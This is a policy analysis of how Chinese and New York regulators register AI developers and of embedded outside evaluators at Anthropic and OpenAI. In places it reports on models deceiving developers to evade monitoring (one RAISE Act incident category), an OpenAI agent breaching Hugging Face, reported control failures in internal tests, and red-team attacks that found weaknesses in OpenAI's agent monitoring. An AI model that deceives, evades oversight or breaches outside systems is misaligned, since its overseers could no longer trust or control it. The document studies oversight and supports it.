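Read literally, Article 26 removes only the expert review. The project remains on the list, so the company would still have to enter it on the national platform.

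### What the ethics platform contains

The platform's user manual (2023) describes separate records for the responsible organisations, their committees and the listed projects. Organisations enter the information, and officials can search the projects by name, leader, status and whether they receive public money. A ministry could therefore find privately funded projects, which American officials often cannot do from their grant records. The platform requires an account, so a journalist or a rival company cannot look for missing projects as they could in the public database that Jordan proposed.

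An organisation must register its committee within 30 days of creating it and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. It has to register individual projects only if they are on the list and have been approved, so the platform has no entry for projects that the organisation's own committee rejects or for approved projects outside the list. The platform is therefore useful for identifying which organisations review AI research, but it contains little about what most of them are working on.

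### Two registers of public services

The Cyberspace Administration's registers have a different purpose. Rules from 2022 require providers to file recommendation algorithms, which choose videos, rank search results or assign work to delivery drivers, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), explains that rules from 2023 extended filing to "deep synthesis", which includes generating text, voices and images. Companies that supply the technology to such services must also file.

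A separate register covers generative AI services with the same power to influence the public. Developers apply through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a chatbot usually needs to be on both registers. Applications that only call a filed model need a lighter local registration.

| | Ethics platform | Algorithm register | Generative AI register |
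|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new committee, or approval of a listed project | A recommendation or synthesis service that can influence opinion | A generative service that can influence opinion |
| What the state receives | Committee members and rules; project plans and reviews | The provider's name, the type and use of the algorithm, and a self-assessment | Details of the service and a safety assessment |
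| What the public sees | Nothing | The provider and a description of the algorithm | A list of services; the model's name and filing number in each product |

By 31 October 2026 the generative AI register listed 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice does not give a total for the algorithm register.

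The generative AI register has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that it had 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 for the end of 2025.

These figures count services, not models or companies, and one company can offer several services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million in six months* (2026) reports that China had 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields in June 2026. Even if each filed service came from a different one of these companies, the register would include only about 12% of them. The others are not necessarily breaking the rules, because many make robots, sell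 to other businesses or build on somebody else's model.

The filing number helps with enforcement because products must show it prominently. A chatbot without one would stand out, much as an unlicensed model would under the MONITOR Act.

### A model with no public users

Article 2 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model to do AI research and lets only its own engineers use it. The company does not have to file the model as a generative AI service, however capable it is. The company probably does not have to put the model on the algorithm register either, because the model is not part of an internet service.

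Officials already know the name and address of a company that runs a popular chatbot, so a review board could use the developers in the filing register as its first list of organisations to question. The list would be fairly complete for companies with well-known chatbots, but its entries would describe the models those companies sell, which may be weaker than the ones they keep private. A laboratory that had never launched a public service could be missing from the register.

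The ethics measures are more likely to catch the Hangzhou model because they cover research and development as well as products. The project leader must assess the risks and apply for review if the work could threaten, for example, public order or human health. But an AI that designs other AIs is not clearly on the list for expert review. The company's committee could approve it without telling the government, except perhaps in its annual report.

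Chinese officials could close much of this gap without a new law, since the ministries can add items to the list, though its three AI items have not changed since 2023. If they added any training run above a compute threshold, or any system meant to automate AI research, developers would need approval from government-appointed experts before starting, even for a model they intended to keep private. The expert panels would need members able to judge such work.

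### How the committees have worked

The best evidence on the committees comes from *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026), a survey of 313 Chinese institutions conducted between May and July 2024, roughly six months after the first measures took effect.

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Share with an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 100% | None reported |
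| Universities | 99 | 86.9% | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% | 13 |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had an ethics committee, and only four (4.5% of the 89) had one large enough to meet the rules. Yet 84 said they assessed the risks of their research. Some may have done this carefully without a committee, but a government that relied on the companies' own descriptions would get a much more favorable impression of them than one that counted committee members.

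Xia and colleagues sent the survey to institutions that had taken part in national biomedical projects, so it is weak evidence about the leading AI companies. Some of the 89 companies may not have needed a committee, and others may have set one up since. The hospitals' perfect score probably reflects their longer experience with reviewing research on patients. Companies, which matter most for frontier AI, had no comparable tradition.

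In interviews, some institutions also complained that their committees had a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards and opaque procedures. Projects were not always checked properly after approval, and the system for holding violators responsible was weak. Many committees had plenty of biomedical scientists but too few experts in ethics, law or sociology. Xia and colleagues also criticise the lack of a regular way for the public to take part.

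Some institutions have since written broad rules for AI. In April 2026 the University of Science and Technology of China's research institute in Suzhou issued an ethics committee charter requiring advance review of teaching and research projects that raise questions of AI ethics. The committee could therefore review early research that the national list leaves out, but it would also have to read many harmless student projects.

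In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI development zones. The programme is meant to find practical ways of carrying out the new reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The ministry was therefore still working out how to run the system after the measures had taken effect.

### Inspecting the registered services

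In 2026, police across China inspected some of the companies behind registered models and services. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* (2026) reports that, besides the problems with training data, they found more than 200 AI services that had not carried out a compulsory cybersecurity scheme. One leading developer did not know how its suppliers hired and trained the people who labelled its data.

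The police also found that some companies did not follow their written policies, which makes any register that depends on self-assessment less reliable. The article does not say how the police chose the companies, so the 60% may not be typical. Most operators had concentrated on stopping their models from giving inappropriate answers. This is a natural response to rules that require services to respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content, but it does little to reveal whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

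### The case for the Chinese system

The industry ministry presents ethics review as a response to algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. It argues that better review will help the industry grow, and it promises technical tools and cheaper services for small companies. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert in industry and information technology, who calls the 2026 measures an important improvement to the country's existing ethics rules.

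These are reasonable goals, and support for small companies could persuade some of them to come forward. The service centres could also teach the rules to developers who have not heard of them.

The system's political purpose makes it harder to judge. Two of its three registers are based on the power to influence public opinion, and the expert-review list includes the same concern. A committee could stop a dangerous experiment, but officials could also use the system to suppress research or speech they disliked. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often either happens, because they have no access to the ethics platform.

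### Plans for new legislation

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover a model during training, when it is usually missing from the Cyberspace Administration's registers. The new rules would reveal the Hangzhou company's model only if they required developers to report a model when they start training it, even if they never plan to offer it to the public.

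## New York's register of large AI developers

New York's register will list companies, unlike China's filing registers, which list algorithms and services. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

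### What a developer must file

Under section 1428, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- a first, second and third contact for questions from officials

A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who owned that much in the previous five years. Twenty investors with 4% each could therefore own 80% of a private company without appearing in its statement. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must name only those who own 50% or more. A subsidiary of a public company would name its parent, but an independent public company would usually have nobody to name.

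The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. Section 1428 does not itself require training plans, the locations of computing sites or the names of models, so a new training run does not change the reported information. A company that registered in January 2027 could train several larger models before January 2029 without amending its statement, but European law would require it to notify the European Commission of each model above the threshold that it meant to sell in the EU.

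The statement must contain any information that the office running New York's register requires, and the Act lets that office add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. California's officials have no such broad power to make rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. New York could therefore try to add planned training runs to the statement without a new law, although a developer might challenge this in court.

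The registration portal does not yet seem to include questions about future training or computing sites. A guide to the law in the National Law Review mentions no such questions. It tells developers to set up access, confirm that their staff are authorised to act for the company, and submit the disclosure information.

### A thousand dollars a day

A developer that fails to file or to correct false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would allow penalties up to a thousand times higher. New York's officials must also know that a developer exists before they can send it a notice.

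The attorney general may be able to seek larger penalties. According to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement might count as such a document, but the National Law Review treats the two sets of penalties as separate. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that do not register.

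Publicity may put more pressure on well-known companies than the fines do. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, so people would quickly notice if either were missing. A private company that does not publish its accounts could stay off the list for longer without being noticed, because outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the law or had less than $500 million in revenue.

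### Internal models, incidents and tips

The state will learn more about dangerous models from other parts of the Act. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* requires a large frontier developer to send the office a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Under current guidance the summary is due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so if a company began using a new model on 2 January 2027, it might not have to report the risks until 30 April. Developers can agree a different schedule with the office, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to consider asking for fewer summaries.

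This duty can cover models that a company never sells, which China's generative AI register leaves out. However, the office receives only a summary of the company's own judgement, so if the company underestimates a risk, the summary will too. The summaries are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, though the office can share them with other agencies.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

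- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk by doing so.

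A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt. It would probably not have to report a repeat of the OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face either, if the breach caused no injuries, did limited damage and involved no such deception.

Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An employee could use this channel to report an incident at a company that had never registered. The channel would be less suitable for reporting that a company was training a large model without registering, because the form is for incidents.

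Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about a new frontier model when they release it, but they face little risk if they don't, because the attorney general's penalties under the Act apply only to large frontier developers.

### DIGIT and its portal

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the register. The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

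DIGIT is new and small. In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be its first full-time employee, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, WRFA reported. Gilman had been general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. Other staff in the department were already working on the law, and more were due to join. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reported that the state had budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff but had not said how many people the office would eventually employ.

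The registered developers will pay for DIGIT's work on the Act. If that work cost $10.4 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1.04 million. (The Act calls for "pro rata shares" but does not say how to calculate them.) If officials found an unregistered company, they could collect its unpaid share on top of the daily penalty. The other companies would have a small reason to report an unregistered competitor, since an eleventh payer would save each of them about $95,000 a year.

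The portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). On the same day, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers from across the state will test advanced AI systems, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it may learn nothing about unreleased models.

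A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. The unit could pursue a developer that refused to register, but it would need evidence that the developer had met both the computing and revenue tests. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no explicit power to enter a company's premises or examine its computers.

### Four developers and the list

Suppose four developers have each trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

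| Developer | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company with $10 billion in revenue that sells a chatbot in New York | Yes | It passes both tests |
| A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing | No | Investors' money is not revenue |
| A foreign laboratory with $800 million in revenue, whose model New Yorkers can download | Only if it cooperates | It probably has to register, but the state may be unable to make it |
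| A New York university doing academic research | No | It is exempt |

The $10 billion company would have to register no matter where its headquarters were. Its revenue would not have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained such a model would qualify. But the bill text from the New York State Senate limits the Act to frontier models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If the company trained a second model in Texas and let only its Texan engineers use it, the company could argue that it did not have to give New York a summary of that model's risks. This argument would probably fail if even one engineer used the model from an office in Manhattan.

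The start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so New York's register would not cover it, for the same reason that the FRONTIER Act's might not cover Safe Superintelligence.

If the start-up began selling the model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would not have to register until January 2028, because the test is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. It would have to register sooner if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled it, since the Act combines affiliates' revenues. An investor with a large stake but no control would not count as an affiliate.

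The foreign laboratory probably deploys its model in New York by offering it for download, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to others to use, modify or copy. But if the laboratory had no staff or property in the United States, New York would have trouble collecting a penalty and could not recall copies already downloaded. A foreign government's own laboratory might not have to register, because the Act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

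The exemption for universities covers accredited institutions in New York, but only for their academic research on AI models. Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing consortium with private backers, is also exempt. A private university in Massachusetts would not be, so it would apparently have to register if it had $6 billion in revenue, trained a model above the threshold and let New Yorkers use it. Few universities could afford to train such a model.

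Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: What Frontier Model Developers Need To Know*, written before lawmakers settled the final text, describes a narrower exemption that did not cover universities that transferred their intellectual property to a company. The final text has no such condition. A company that acquired a university's model and did no training of its own might also stay off the list, because the act defines a frontier developer by who trained the model.

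### From computing costs to revenue

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: New Compliance Requirements For Frontier AI Developers*, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The definition did not use revenue. A model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, or if its developer made it by distilling another frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

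The spending test would have covered the start-up. On Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, its training run would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $280 million, at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour.

The distillation test covered much smaller models. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 4% of the compute in New York's main threshold and cost about $5.9 million at the same speed and price. If its teacher had been a frontier model with similar abilities, the smaller model would have counted as a frontier model too. But the company would have been a large developer only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The test would therefore have covered more of the large developers' models without identifying many new developers.

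Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after technology companies lobbied against it (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum, she wrote that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and dropped the distillation test. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul said building on California's law would create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states.

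The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change narrows the group of large developers but may make it easier for them to comply in several states. The same deal produced DIGIT, a new office to receive developers' reports, which Hochul promised in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York therefore gained an office to keep a register, but the register will leave out some of the companies that would have been most useful to include.

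Revenue has the practical advantage that accountants already measure it, whereas two companies might put very different values on the use of chips they already own. Most start-ups would probably have been exempt under either test, but the spending test would have covered the few with enough money to train a frontier model, which a review board would particularly want to hear from.

Either New York or Congress could register every frontier developer. If New York did, it would probably need to exempt the smaller ones from paying toward DIGIT's running costs. Otherwise, a start-up with no income might owe the state a million dollars a year.

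### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 has no register like New York's, so the public can identify large developers mainly from the safety frameworks they must publish. People can notice when a famous company hasn't published one, but a less famous company could say it had not passed the thresholds.

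California requires frontier laboratories to have protections for whistleblowers. These could help identify a developer, since an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company has passed the computing threshold without disclosing it. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, though other laws may protect them. California also gives oversight to its Office of Emergency Services instead of a financial regulator, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

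Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes requirements similar to California's, plus independent safety audits, but mentions no register. An auditor could find that a company had trained larger models than it admitted, but only after someone had established that the company needed an audit. A developer that had never come forward would be unlikely to arrange one.

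A start-up with no revenue would not have the duties of a large developer in either New York or California. A review board that combined the two states' records would therefore miss the start-up unless the company had released a frontier model or reported an incident.

### How far one state can reach

Some developers on New York's list may train all their models outside the state, so critics can object that one state is regulating a national industry. American courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states too heavily. New York can reply that the Act covers only models with a link to the state, and that states routinely require outside companies to register before doing business there. This reply is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because its developer may have done nothing to seek users in New York.

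President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. According to Mondaq's March 2026 summary of the Act, another distinct state standard conflicts with the administration's wish for a single national law.

Supporters of the Act reply that the states are filling a gap left by the federal government, which Hochul has accused of failing to act. Alex Bores, one of the Act's sponsors, said that New York had defeated an attempt to stop the Act through executive action. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Federal agencies would have to win in court, or Congress would have to override the Act. The revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand.

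Companies can also complain about duplicate filings. A developer might have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under definitions that may differ slightly. New York's law offers some relief, because DIGIT can approve an equivalent federal rule on incidents and let developers follow it instead, as long as they send DIGIT copies. The Act has no similar option for registration.

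Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then learn about risks that a developer had reported only to New York. Those states would still have to agree to accept the shared reports before companies could stop filing separately with them.

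The disclosure statement should add little paperwork, since it consists of facts that any company's lawyers would already have. A private company that often raises money might have to update it more frequently, because each new investor with a stake of at least 5% could count as a material change.

Hochul is also considering requiring kill switches, which would let someone isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). To order a shutdown, officials would need to know which models a developer was running and where, but developers do not currently have to include this information in the disclosure statement.

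## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Even a complete register of developers would not show a review board which of their unreleased models are dangerous. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of the report, those models are far more capable than the public ones, and researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

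Axios cited more than two dozen sources, but outsiders cannot check how well they represent the staff. In their reported replies, the companies did not deny that such models existed. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

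Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. This would keep dangerous abilities away from the public, but a board would have to rely more on rules that cover internal use, such as New York's requirement for quarterly summaries. An unreleased model can still do harm if somebody steals it, an employee misuses it or it escapes control, as in the Hugging Face breach.

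Both companies now let some outsiders examine unreleased models. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier evaluators often had limited access to the model, little information and little time.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

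METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

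The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic aims to share architectural details, after an internal check, when the risk justifies it.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto a finding, but it can remove information in narrow categories that the two sides have agreed on in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

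Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who receive more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and published accounts mention no minimum period and nothing that would stop the company from ending it. METR's position was weaker in an earlier exercise with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could disclose non-public information only with those companies' approval, and a company could withdraw without public notice. If Anthropic ended the present arrangement, people would probably notice, because the company has announced it so prominently.

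### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Time and publication |
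|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward)? | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
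| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough? | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; an eight-week follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

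OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope beforehand. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to study internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also request publication delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It can restrict Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям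 для проверки на саботаж*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessments with published lengths run for weeks or months, so OpenAI could stop working with an assessor by declining to agree on another assessment, without having to cancel one.

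Evaluators can find problems even during a short visit. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Both tests had a definite target, but a board looking for dangerous projects would want evaluators who could follow a clue from one project to another.

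### Measuring the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example so far of what evaluators can learn from inside access. Anthropic treats this work as separate from that of the six embedded evaluators because it began earlier and under different terms.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

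METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this last figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's older models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

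METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. By this rough calculation, AI made the pace about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2).

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The rough figure of 1.7 is consistent with that statement, but METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already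 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on its observations of current ones. Investors and officials could now compare Anthropic's judgement with an outside one, though the timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

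### What outsiders could not measure

Much of the evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that one of them, Mythos, was a jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

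Outsiders also could not rule out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. METR saw the company's figures and was confident that this was not the cause. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores could not have settled the question, because gains from better training methods would tend to show up as higher compute estimates.

To estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, evaluators needed to know how the researchers worked. In informal Slack polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and individual speedups do not make the whole company equally faster. If the polls had leaked without the other data, the public might have greatly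 overestimated the acceleration.

Anthropic had disclosed some information about the acceleration. The technical document it published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, which the public could not verify.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than it has over the six embedded evaluators. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss.

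Readers cannot check some of METR's conclusions because evidence is missing. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text.

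Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing the details made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

The argument for these redactions is reasonable if the danger comes partly from the speed of the AI race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which reason applied to which passage. A second evaluator could help by reading the complete evidence and publishing only whether it agreed with METR. A public board could do the same if its members were legally required to protect trade secrets.

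Anyone who holds this information becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

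### Employees as a source

An evaluator cannot always tell from documents and test scores where to look. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". They may know that a team skipped a test, that a model behaved strangely, or that a manager rejected a warning.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits how Apollo can talk to OpenAI employees and use what it learns from them. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo's staff can ask OpenAI to approve more people. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

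The rule on confirmation protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But requiring staff to go through OpenAI first probably deters those with the most worrying information, because they cannot approach Apollo without OpenAI knowing. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Whistleblower laws may not fill this gap. California's SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act on the report. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

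SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee who told METR about a danger without permission might have to rely on another law for protection. SB 53 also seems not to cover engineers who discover a danger but have no safety role, or the evaluators themselves, who are not the developer's employees. People can also report dangers through the European Union's whistleblower tool, but those reports go to the AI Office rather than to evaluators.

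### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, October 2026).

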